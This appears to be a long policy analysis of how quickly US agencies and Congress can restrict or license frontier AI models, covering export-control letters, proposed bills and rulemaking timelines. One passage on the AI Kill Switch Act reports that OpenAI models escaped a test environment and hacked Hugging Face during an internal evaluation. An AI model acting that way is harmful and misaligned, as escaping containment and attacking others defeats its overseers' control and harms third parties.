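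The new rule took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it, four days after its release. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, to obtain a licence. The rule tightened control over the chips that train models, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights. That was the only entry on the list written for the models themselves.

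| Action | Issued | Binding from | Public comment | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | May 15, 2025, for most duties | Until May 15, 2025 | Enforcement dropped May 13, 2025; mostly rescinded November 19, 2026 |
| Letter to Anthropic | June 12, 2026 | June 12, 2026 | None | June 30, 2026 |
| Remote access rule | November 15, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | Until January 19, 2027 | Still in force |

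The four days are good evidence that BIS can bind an industry almost as soon as it has a finished text, but they don't measure how long the text takes to produce. BIS promised in May 2025 to publish a regulation formalising the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and took 18 months to do so, even though no comment period or APA lawsuit delayed it. The exemption removes the waiting periods and weakens the threat of litigation, but officials still have to decide what they want. BIS also chose to give exporters four months to prepare for the AI Diffusion Rule, since companies can't easily adopt a worldwide licensing system overnight.

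### Reviews and requests without a rule

Some of the government's influence over releases is not based on any published legal document. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in code-breaking and electronic surveillance, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. He writes that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", and likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The administration also asked developers to pause some work related to breaking encryption, though it is unclear whether all of them did.

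VandeHei does not name the rejected models or identify a legal power that the government used to reject them. "Rejected" could mean anything from a formal refusal to a developer's decision to do more work after a worrying test result. The report is still the most direct evidence that federal officials have stopped or delayed releases under the officially voluntary system set up by Executive Order 14409.

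OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is a better documented case. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model, at the government's request, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) describes this as an agreement to let the administration screen the model's users. OpenAI called it a short-term step toward a repeatable process, and Axios reports that the company considered the government's reviews unsustainable.

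A request like this works because the company knows what the government could do next. Suppose a refusal might lead to an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's, while a staged release would cost six days of sales. The developer is better off agreeing if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than about 33 percentage points. The government can also hurt a company in other ways. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk in early March, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

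Officials need no statute, draft or comment period to make a request, so informal pressure can be faster than even an is-informed letter. It also leaves a court with very little to review. A developer that has agreed to wait has no order to challenge and a strong interest in staying on good terms with the officials who asked. But informal pressure depends on the company's cooperation. A developer that thought the government was bluffing, or that had few federal contracts and few foreign users, could release its model anyway.

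### What critics say about acting this way

The June letter covered two models from one company. If other models could do the same things, as Anthropic's tests indicated, the control did little to reduce the danger. BIS could cover more models by sending letters to every leading developer. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, in which BIS would identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category of the export list. This would still be quick, but officials would have to agree on a threshold, which the letter had let them avoid. Any export control would also have to rest on statutes whose scope lawyers dispute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing for the June action "novel and uncertain".

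The letter's secrecy drew as much criticism as its scope. The department did not publish the June 12 letter, and its wording became public only when Bloomberg printed it on June 16. Hoefer argues that each such decision becomes a precedent, and that the precedents can add up to a rule nobody has debated. He describes two principles that might explain the letter. Under the first, the government would control a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, and Anthropic had a strong defence. Under the second, the government would control any model with a sensitive capability, which would include nearly every leading model. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which principle applies, but Lutnick never said. Hoefer also points out that no published standard links the Commerce Department's tests of leading models to restrictions.

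The four members of Congress raised the same point in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what criteria the department had used, whether it had assessed other models against them, and what would lead it to lift the requirement. They also asked whether it had skipped a public notice process that ECRA itself sets out for emerging technologies. If that process applied, the APA exemption alone would not have justified acting without notice.

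Without published criteria, it is hard to tell a security measure from a punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, wrote that he could not tell whether the directive was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness on security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus gave a less sinister explanation for why officials singled out Anthropic. He argued that the government had simply believed the company, which had itself described Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly. Officials may have had both motives, and it is not possible to tell from the June 12 letter.

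Finally, officials can undo these measures as quickly as they impose them. Spencer Fane calls the June 30 withdrawal a ceasefire, since nothing in it prevents Lutnick from sending another letter. Quick reversal is also a problem for people who want lasting controls. A new administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule by press release. It does help in an emergency, because a mistaken shutdown can end in 18 days, whereas repealing an ordinary rule usually takes another round of rulemaking. But a control that short is likely to end before a court can decide whether it was lawful, and the next developer to receive a letter will face the same uncertainty.

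Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute that sets a fair and transparent process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, with safeguards against political favouritism, in an essay days before the letter arrived. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis for the June action at least plausible, but also thinks the government needs Congress to set standards for switching models on and off.

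## The view that Congress can write speed into the law

Most of the delay in the ordinary process comes from statutes and executive orders, and Congress can override both. If a new act set its own timetable for licensing AI models, that timetable would replace the APA's, and the White House could not lengthen it by executive order. On this view, the earlier example takes 847 days because Congress usually grants an agency broad power and leaves it to make the hard choices.

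Suppose Congress passed an act on March 1, 2027, that banned the release after June 1 of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless the Commerce Department had licensed it. The act would list what an applicant must submit. It would give the department 90 days to publish its tests in a rule that takes effect on publication, with public comment afterwards, and it would let the Commerce Secretary halt a dangerous model from the first day. Licensing would begin three months after enactment. Congress would have set the threshold itself, which is probably the decision an agency would take longest to make and defend. However well the act was drafted, the department would still need people who could run the tests.

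### Duties that need no rule

Congress saves the most time when it imposes a duty on developers directly in the statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, does this in its transparency provisions. Within a year of enactment, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, hire an outside auditor and register with the Department of Commerce. Every developer of a frontier model would also have to publish a report when it deploys a new one, starting at enactment because the bill sets no later date. Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million each per day. Most of these duties would bind developers even if the department never issued a rule.

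The drawback is that Congress has to know what it wants before anyone has tried it. The bill lists the topics a framework must cover but lets each developer choose its own risk thresholds. Commerce is supposed to add minimum requirements by rule, but if it is late, a developer could comply with a weak framework that touches on every topic. Many safety groups object to leaving so much to the companies. A September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for binding standards set by the government.

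A threshold written into a statute is also hard to change. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce raise the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations by rule but not lower it, so the department could not cover smaller models that turned out to be just as dangerous.

Some duties that appear to bind companies directly take effect only after the agency acts. The same bill requires the largest developers (over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending) to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The duty begins a year after Commerce first licenses an organisation with capacity for the work, and Commerce must write the licensing rules before that. If the first licence took two years, the duty would begin three years after enactment, and developers could lawfully go without a verifier until then. A fixed calendar date would avoid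 this delay but might require developers to hire verifiers before any exist.

A general duty of care needs even less drafting. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators considered requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Such a duty could bind developers immediately, but they might not learn what it meant until a court applied it, possibly after the harm had happened.

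### Defaults for a late agency

Congress can also write a default that applies until the agency acts. Lawyers call a harsh default a "hammer". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, contains a mild default. It gives the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, 90 days to update the bill's definitions of covered companies and systems. Until then, the bill covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary could therefore order a shutdown on the day the bill became law.

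The bill has no such default for its other main provision. Companies do not have to keep a working means of shutting a system down until the department requires it by rule. If the rule were late, the Secretary might order a shutdown that a company had no tested way to carry out.

For licensing, the important default is what happens when officials miss the deadline for deciding an application. If the law treats silence as refusal, developers have a strong reason to help the department finish its work, but an understaffed office could stop the whole industry without deciding anything. If the law treats silence as approval after, say, 30 days, the office is under pressure to decide, but a developer gains by submitting an application too complicated to review in a month. Either default saves time, but Congress would have to choose between wrongly refusing some applications and wrongly approving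 others.

### Deadlines for the agency

By setting a statutory deadline, Congress tells an agency to put one rule ahead of its other work. Outsiders can also go to court to enforce the deadline, because the APA lets a court compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld. The FRONTIER Act gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue three sets of rules, covering minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing of verification organisations, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The bill requires notice and comment for every rule under it.

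These instructions cannot be met on the ordinary schedule, under which White House reviews and public comment alone take 240 days. When a law requires an agency to move faster, Executive Order 12866 requires it to follow the review procedures only as far as practicable. If each review took 30 days and the public had 30 days to comment, the department would have 90 days left to draft the rules and answer the comments. A major rule would then take effect 60 days after publication, about eight months after enactment.

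The 90-day deadline in the AI Kill Switch Act is much harder to meet. A 30-day comment period would leave officials 60 days for everything else, and the bill would have them repeat the process every year.

Agencies often miss such deadlines. The main study of the subject, *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) by the law professors Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, used about two decades of entries in the Unified Agenda to compare agency actions with and without deadlines. Actions with deadlines finished only modestly sooner. Agencies working to a deadline were also more likely to issue rules without taking comments first.

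The study covers timing and procedure. It cannot settle whether deadlines produce weaker rules, because the Unified Agenda does not record the quality of rules. Rules issued without prior comment have had less outside checking, which is a reason to expect more mistakes, though some may have been too simple to need it. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the deadline, because Congress may set deadlines for rules it considers urgent, which agencies would have hurried anyway, or for rules it expects agencies to neglect.

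The usual remedy for a missed deadline is also weak. Someone has to sue, and a court that agrees will normally order only a new timetable, because judges cannot write the rule. A deadline works better when paired with a default that takes effect if the agency misses it, because the delay then immediately hurts someone.

### Permission to skip steps

If Congress wants an agency to skip notice and comment, it should say so in plain words. The APA provides that a later statute changes its requirements only if it does so expressly. A short deadline does not clearly meet that test, and courts have disagreed about how far such a deadline excuses an agency from taking comments.

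Congress could give more limited permission by authorizing only an interim final rule, as in the imaginary act above. Under the ordinary time periods, this would cut the wait before the rule takes effect from 300 days to 150, because the comment period and the second White House review would no longer come first. If the act also made the rule effective on publication, only the 90 days of White House review would remain, and Congress could shorten that too. The larger saving may come from not having to answer hundreds of comments before the rule takes effect, work that accounted for six months of the 847-day estimate.

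An interim rule binds people before anyone outside government has pointed out its mistakes. Once the rule is in force, the department also has little reason to revisit it. Congress could make the rule expire after a year unless the department replaced it with a final one, but if the department missed that deadline, the industry would have no rule.

A full exemption from the APA, like the one in the Export Control Reform Act, goes further, covering both notice and comment and court review. Congress could instead waive notice and comment but keep court review. A court could then still ask whether the department had considered the important aspects of the problem, but the department would have fewer comments and less analysis to show that it had. Officials who feared losing in court might write explanations as long as before. An exemption from the Paperwork Reduction Act would have few drawbacks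 by comparison, but it would save at most 90 days.

Neither of the bills introduced in July exempts its rules from notice and comment. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, calls the bill's rulemaking power "narrow". These limits may help the bill win votes, since companies are less alarmed by a regulator that must consult the public.

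The FRONTIER Act would save time by letting the Secretary of Commerce appoint the new Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. A text from the House Science Committee (2026) also aims to shorten the start-up period, by giving Commerce 60 days to establish an AI security centre. A deadline for setting up an office is easier to meet than a deadline for a rule, because the work is internal and has no comment period.

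### Emergency orders and the courts

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a single named model by emergency order, without a general rule. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several kinds of incident. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would take effect when the developer received it. The developer would ordinarily get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger were too imminent.

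Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1. The developer would have until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would lapse by April 15. To keep the model offline after that, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings of fact. That order could last 90 days, until July 14, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

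Except for some constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it. The federal trial court in Washington would then have sole jurisdiction. It could set aside the final order if it was arbitrary, but filing the case would not suspend the order. A provisional order as short as the 18-day controls on Anthropic would escape ordinary court review if it never became final. Defying a provisional order could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million for one violation over 45 days, and a wilful violation could mean prison.

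In other respects the developer would be better protected than Anthropic was in June. The order would have to describe the danger and state what would end it. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. Congress would receive a copy within three days. But the public would see only final orders, so a provisional order could stay secret for six weeks.

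The bill would also take away some of the speed the executive already has. It would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If Commerce sent another export control letter, the developer could argue that it was really an emergency order and ask the court to block it. Commerce could reply that its concern was diversion to foreign military intelligence, one of the reasons it gave in June. The outcome might depend on how officials had worded the letter.

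The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after an incident, such as a loss of control, at least 10 deaths, or $100 million in damage that the developer did not intend. The Secretary could not use this power to block the release of a model merely because officials thought it dangerous. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. This would give it quicker access to a court than the FRONTIER Act would, but the shutdown order would have no expiry date.

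The bill's definition of an incident could cause delay if officials first had to argue over its meaning during an emergency. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the bill appeared days after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation. The bill excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". The company could argue that this exclusion covers such an escape, and the government could argue that the test ended when the models got out.

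Limiting court review has drawbacks even when the order is sound. Judges correct mistakes, and an official who expects no review has less reason to check the evidence. The limits may also save less time than expected, because courts read them narrowly and developers can challenge them as unconstitutional.

### The proposals compared

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed at least seven versions of federal oversight for advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the newest three: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. In the table, CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's existing AI testing body.

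| Proposal | Agency | Power over a model | Rulemaking deadlines and exemptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Commerce, through CAISI | Safety frameworks and outside audits, with fines up to $1 million a day | Sponsors reworked the frontier model provisions as the FRONTIER Act | Discussion draft, June 4 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce | Emergency suspension; no licence needed for release | 180 days for three sets of rules; no exemption from notice and comment | Introduced July 23 and sent to two committees |
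| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security | Shutdown order after an incident | 90 days, then every year; no exemption from notice and comment | Introduced July 23 |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Under negotiation | Blocking the release of unsafe models | No text public in mid-September | In negotiation in September |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Commerce, through CAISI | Government testing and standards; blocking and halting | Halting orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Outline November 19; discussion draft by December 4 |
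| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Commerce | Blocking dangerous models; no binding safety standards | Not reported | New version by December 4 |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Commerce | Approval required before release | Not reported | Presented in the Senate by December 4 |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing regime. The other plans mostly let developers release a model unless officials step in, which is quicker to set up because the government does not have to decide on every model before anyone can use it.

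Drafters have generally given the government power to stop a model quickly and left the standards for later, most clearly in the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three newest plans, partly because CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. They call the 18-month wait its biggest problem, and it is far longer than the 300 days of fixed waiting in the ordinary process. The sponsors may think a new regulator needs that long to hire evaluators and write credible tests. In the meantime, the Secretary could halt models without published standards for deciding which ones to halt, which is what critics of the June action complained about.

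### The time it takes to pass a law

The obvious objection is that Congress is slower than any agency. In June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images posted without consent. A Senate bill to create an AI Safety Review Office within the Commerce Department died when the previous Congress ended. Another Senate bill, introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, has not passed. It would bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme.

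Legislative work moved faster in 2026 but produced no law. Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page Great American AI Act draft on June 4. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes immediate opposition from safety groups. Ten days later, Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour also opposed it. The sponsors turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. LegiScan's online record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action in early September.

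The Senate was no quicker. Stan reports that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, cancelled a session to amend and vote on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In September, the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. In November, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline and were still asking experts for advice on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

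By December 5, 184 days had passed since the first draft, slightly more than the FRONTIER Act would give Commerce to write its rules. Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

This history is a good reason to doubt that a licensing law will come quickly, but it is no reason to prefer the ordinary process. If no existing statute lets an agency license models, Congress has to act before either a fast or a slow rulemaking can begin. That wait is the same for both, and good drafting still shortens everything that follows. The objection is stronger if an agency already has enough power, because the agency could start on a rule now while Congress negotiates.

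Some of the time spent on a bill serves the same purpose as a comment period. In June, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, pointed out that, unlike state laws, the draft Great American AI Act did not count a model's deception of its developer as a safety incident or limit catastrophic risk to harm from a single incident. The July bill added both provisions. Whether or not the sponsors were responding to that analysis, outsiders had seven weeks to find gaps in the text before anyone introduced it. If Congress has already taken advice on the threshold and the main duties, the public loses less when the agency skips a second round of comment on the same questions.

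But the drafting tools can also slow a bill down. Each one takes a protection away from somebody, and a developer who would accept a licensing rule that allowed a comment period and a court challenge may lobby hard against one that didn't. Overriding state laws might have won over some companies, but safety groups disliked that part of the June draft most, and none of the three newest plans would displace stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act had sponsors from both parties in early December, including one Republican.

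## How long new rules and licensing schemes have taken

The earlier estimate of 847 days, or about 2.3 years, for an ordinary licensing rule is close to the long-run average for the most costly federal rules. But of 16 rules that federal auditors examined in 2009, one took eight months and another took nearly 14 years. The first licence can take years more after a rule is finished. Under two earlier approval schemes, for chemical plants and e-cigarettes, the first approval came more than five years after the binding rule.

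### What researchers have measured

For *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) randomly selected 16 major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies had completed between January 2006 and May 2008. GAO measured the time from when each agency thought work had begun to publication of the final rule. The average was just over four years. Rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission took a little over one year, and those from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took seven. The sample is small, and GAO warned that it does not represent all agencies or rules. Two FDA rules that each took more than ten years also raised the average, and the median was about 3.4 years.

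One of the 16 rules, which set requirements for crew and passengers on private space flights, has a good deal in common with AI licensing. It regulated a new technology that only a handful of companies sold and that had very little accident data. The Department of Transportation finished the rule in 1.9 years, including one year between the proposal and the final version.

The best evidence that rulemaking is quicker than its critics believe is Yackee and Yackee's 2012 test of the ossification thesis. They counted the days from proposal to final rule for the 2,718 final rules that the Interior Department issued through notice and comment from 1950 to 1990. Up to 1975, the department finished about 80 per cent of its rules within 200 days. From 1976, when ossification had supposedly set in, it finished only about 40 per cent that quickly. But it finished 65 per cent of the later rules within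 a year and 90 per cent within roughly two, and only 17 of the 2,718 rules took five years or more. Rulemaking had slowed, as the thesis predicts, but it was still much faster than the five years that McGarity thought an average rule might take.

Their earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and also found little support for the thesis. Procedural constraints even seemed to speed up new proposals, though the effect weakened or reversed as proposals aged. Their later study, *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and found that the agencies appeared to issue rules quickly. But the survey relied on officials' own accounts, and the stakes of state rules are rarely as high as those of a national licensing scheme.

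*Unsafe Delays* (2016), by Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours stronger regulation, reports longer delays. It covers "economically significant" rules, broadly those with an effect of $100 million or more a year, and measures from around each rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda. The group's press release, *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), gives a long-run average of 2.4 years. Rules completed in 2015 took 3.4 years on average, the longest for any year since the data began in 1996, and those completed in the first part of 2016 took 3.8.

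Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that the average rulemaking time rose to more than four years when an agency began with an advance notice, which asks the public for ideas before there is a proposal. It was almost five years if the rule also needed a full analysis of its effect on small businesses. An agency new to AI might well want to start with an advance notice. But it is unclear whether the notice itself causes delay or whether agencies mainly use one for rules that would be slow anyway.

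Studies of individual health and safety agencies have found even longer times. Medical Xpress (2014) summarises a study of the FDA's most important rules, and GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined standards from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The table gives the OSHA result as reported in Safety+Health's *Road to rulemaking*.

| Study | Rules | Clock | Result |
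|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2009 | 16 rules from four agencies, completed 2006–08 | Agency's own start date to final rule | Average just over 4 years |
| Yackee and Yackee, 2012 | 2,718 Interior Department rules, 1950–90 | Proposal to final rule | After 1975, 65% within 1 year and 90% within about 2 |
| Public Citizen, 2016 | Economically significant rules completed since 1996 | First listing in the Unified Agenda to completion | Average 2.4 years; 3.4 in 2015 |
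| FDA study, 2014 | The FDA's most important rules, 2000–12 | Work before the proposal to final rule | Median 7.3 years |
| GAO, 2012 | OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | Start of development to final standard | Average over 7 years; some took 19 |

### Why the answers differ

Estimates of how long a rule takes depend most on when the count begins. The 16 rules GAO reviewed took an average of 4.3 years from the start of work but only 1.6 years from the published proposal, so a count based only on the Federal Register would leave out more than half of the time.

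Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, makes this his first objection to the Interior Department study. He cites research by Wendy Wagner and colleagues on 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, which took an average of four years before the proposal and 1.5 years after it. Pierce blames the courts for the long first stage. He says judges reject final rules that the proposal did not foreshadow, so an agency has to nearly finish its rule before proposing it.

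Pierce then applies the EPA ratio to the Interior Department and suggests that most of its rules took six to eight years in total. This goes too far, because it assumes that an agency managing public land divides its time in the same proportions as one regulating toxic air pollution. It also starts from two years, although most of the Interior rules were final within one. Starting from one year, the same ratio gives a total of about 3.7 years.

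His other main objection is stronger. Like McGarity, he applies the ossification thesis only to high-stakes rules, which he roughly equates with the hundred or so economically significant rules a year. A large sample of ordinary rules consists mostly of rules that nobody expected to be slow. Interior Department records show that from 1974 to 1990, its Fish and Wildlife Service finished slightly less than 60 per cent of its endangered species rules within a year of proposing them, even though the law set a one-year deadline for some of these, compared with virtually all of its other rules. The choice of rules may also explain why Public Citizen's average for OSHA, at 12 years, is higher than GAO's average of more than seven, since Public Citizen counted only economically significant rules.

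Pierce concedes that most studies of high-stakes rules have covered only one or a few cases each. The evidence for his side therefore comes from more relevant rules but weaker samples.

These averages also leave out unfinished rules, even those that have been stuck for nine years. The Interior Department completed about 88 per cent of its proposals, but other agencies may do worse. *Rulemakers’ Professional Experience and Rulemaking Efficiency in U.S. Federal Agencies*, a study of rulemakings from 1999 to 2023, predicts a completion rate of just over 70 per cent when the officials in charge have no outside professional experience, and 80 to 90 per cent when they have the most. The study does not prove that hiring from outside would help, because agencies may give the easier rules to officials with more outside experience. Agencies can also fail to finish rules that Congress has ordered. GAO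 reviewed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and found that most of the rulemakings Congress had required were still incomplete.

Some quick rules are missing too. *On Midnight Regulation* (2016), from the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, criticised a companion Public Citizen paper for excluding rules that agencies had finished before first listing them in the Unified Agenda. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, leaving them out raised the average from 197 days to 376. The Public Citizen paper also set each starting date three months before the agenda's assumed publication date, which added some time to every rule.

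Measuring the time from proposal to final rule leaves out rules that were never proposed. GAO's *Agencies Continue to Use Good Cause and Other Mechanisms to Forgo Public Comments* (2026) found that 128 (11 per cent) of the 1,177 major rules issued between January 2013 and January 2025 were interim or direct final rules without a prior proposal. Pandemic measures account for 55 of the 128. The largest recent collection of rulemaking documents, described in *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), has 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. Some of the extra final rules had probably been proposed before 2016, while others had no proposal.

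Averages by year of completion are especially easy to misread, because finishing old rules can raise them even when an agency is working faster than before. If an agency finishes two new rules that took one year each and an old one that took ten, its average for that year is four years. Outgoing administrations tend to finish as many rules as they can, so part of the rise in 2015 and 2016 may reflect the completion of old rules.

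None of this research establishes how much delay a particular procedure causes. Legal Planet estimated that formal White House review took up between 3 and 9 per cent of the time needed to make economically significant rules, averaging 5.8 per cent. For a rule that takes 2.5 years to make, that average is less than two months. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found hardly any link between White House review and how long the rules took. Agencies may spend months preparing for the review, or negotiating with the White House before it formally begins, and neither finding would include that time.

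Agency officials told GAO that delays had causes such as technical difficulty and managers moving staff to other work. Rules with a statutory deadline or strong support from the agency's leaders tended to move faster. None of the four agencies could say how many staff hours any of the rules had taken.

An AI licensing rule would be new, expensive and controversial, so the figures for economically significant rules are a better guide than those for the Interior Department. The figures for significant rules suggest that it would take two to four years from the start of serious work, with a real chance of taking much longer. The space flight rule shows that an agency can finish sooner when the industry is small and its managers want the rule.

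### Four approval schemes

These averages include rules of every kind. Closer comparisons are schemes in which Congress passed a new law and officials then had to approve particular sites, laboratories, products or reactors. Tobacco has two rows in the table because the 2009 law covered cigarettes immediately but left e-cigarettes to a later rule.

| Scheme | Law | Proposal | Binding rule | First approvals |
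|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical facility security | October 4, 2006 | Draft for comment, December 28, 2006 | April 9, 2007 (interim final) | September 2012 |
| Dangerous pathogens | June 12, 2002 | None | December 13, 2002 (interim final) | Provisional registrations, November 2003 |
| Tobacco: cigarettes | June 22, 2009 | None needed | Duty in the law itself | June 2013 |
| Tobacco: e-cigarettes | June 22, 2009 | April 25, 2014 | May 10, 2016 | October 12, 2021 |
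| Advanced nuclear reactors | January 14, 2019 | October 31, 2024 | Law allows until December 31, 2027 | December 2023, under older rules |

For chemical plants, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to issue an interim final rule requiring high-risk sites to assess their weaknesses and submit a security plan. The department met the deadline, even after allowing about six weeks for public comment on a draft. But it had not yet decided which chemicals, in what quantities, would bring a site under the rule. It published that list in November 2007, more than 13 months after the law was enacted. The equivalent for AI would be a licensing rule that took effect before the agency had decided what level of capability would require a license.

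The law on dangerous pathogens required laboratories to register if they held any listed germ or toxin, including the bacteria that cause anthrax. It also called for an interim final rule in about six months, and the Department of Health and Human Services published one roughly on time. The department could start with an existing list, forms and staff who knew the laboratories, because since 1997 its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had registered laboratories that shipped many of the same materials.

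The Justice Department's security checks on everyone with access to the materials delayed registration. In early November 2003, days before laboratories had to be fully registered, the government amended the rule to let those with complete applications continue operating under provisional certificates. The final rule followed in March 2005, two years after the interim rule took effect.

The tobacco law shows that a requirement written into a statute can take effect quickly, but that decisions on applications can still be slow. Congress barred manufacturers from introducing a new cigarette without the FDA's permission, so the agency didn't need to issue a general rule first. A manufacturer that had already introduced a product since February 2007 could keep selling it during the review if it applied by March 22, 2011. Newer products had to stay off the market until the FDA decided. The agency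 didn't announce its first decisions until June 2013, when it allowed two cigarettes and refused four other products, so the requirement nearly froze the introduction of new cigarettes for more than two years after the March deadline.

The FDA first had to issue a rule extending the law to e-cigarettes. It announced its intention in April 2011 and took three years to publish a proposal, which drew more than 135,000 comments. The agency sent the final rule to the White House about 14 months after the comment period ended, whereas the 847-day estimate allows six months for answering comments. The White House held both the proposed and final rules for more than six months each, although its ordinary limit is 90 days.

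The slowest of the rulemakings also had the longest deadline. In January 2019, Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission almost nine years to write a licensing framework for new types of reactor, because much of the existing framework assumes a conventional water-cooled reactor. Staff sent the commissioners a proposed rule in March 2023, and the commissioners took a year to decide what changes they wanted. In the meantime, developers could apply under the older rules and ask for exemptions where those rules did not fit. Kairos Power got a construction permit for a test reactor this way in December 2023, about two years after it applied and ten months before the proposed rule was published.

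A new AI licensing office could not offer developers that alternative, because there is no older federal licence for them to use. Apart from that difference, the comparison suggests that Congress has a good deal of control over the first wait, since it got an interim rule in six months when it asked for one. But these are only two cases, both about terrorism and from the years after September 11, 2001, when few people in government wanted to be responsible for a delay.

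### From a rule to a working licence office

An agency can issue a rule with a small team of lawyers and economists. Deciding applications requires different people, who must be able to inspect a plant or test a product for each applicant.

Pierce's own example of efficient regulation shows that setting up rules and licensing takes time even without modern procedure. An 1852 law on steamboat safety gave a board of inspectors power to make rules about boilers and license the people who operated them. The board had to give reasons for its decisions, but Congress imposed no other procedure and no court could review the results. Pierce admires the board for taking the necessary steps within five years. That would be far too slow for AI models that developers replace every few months.

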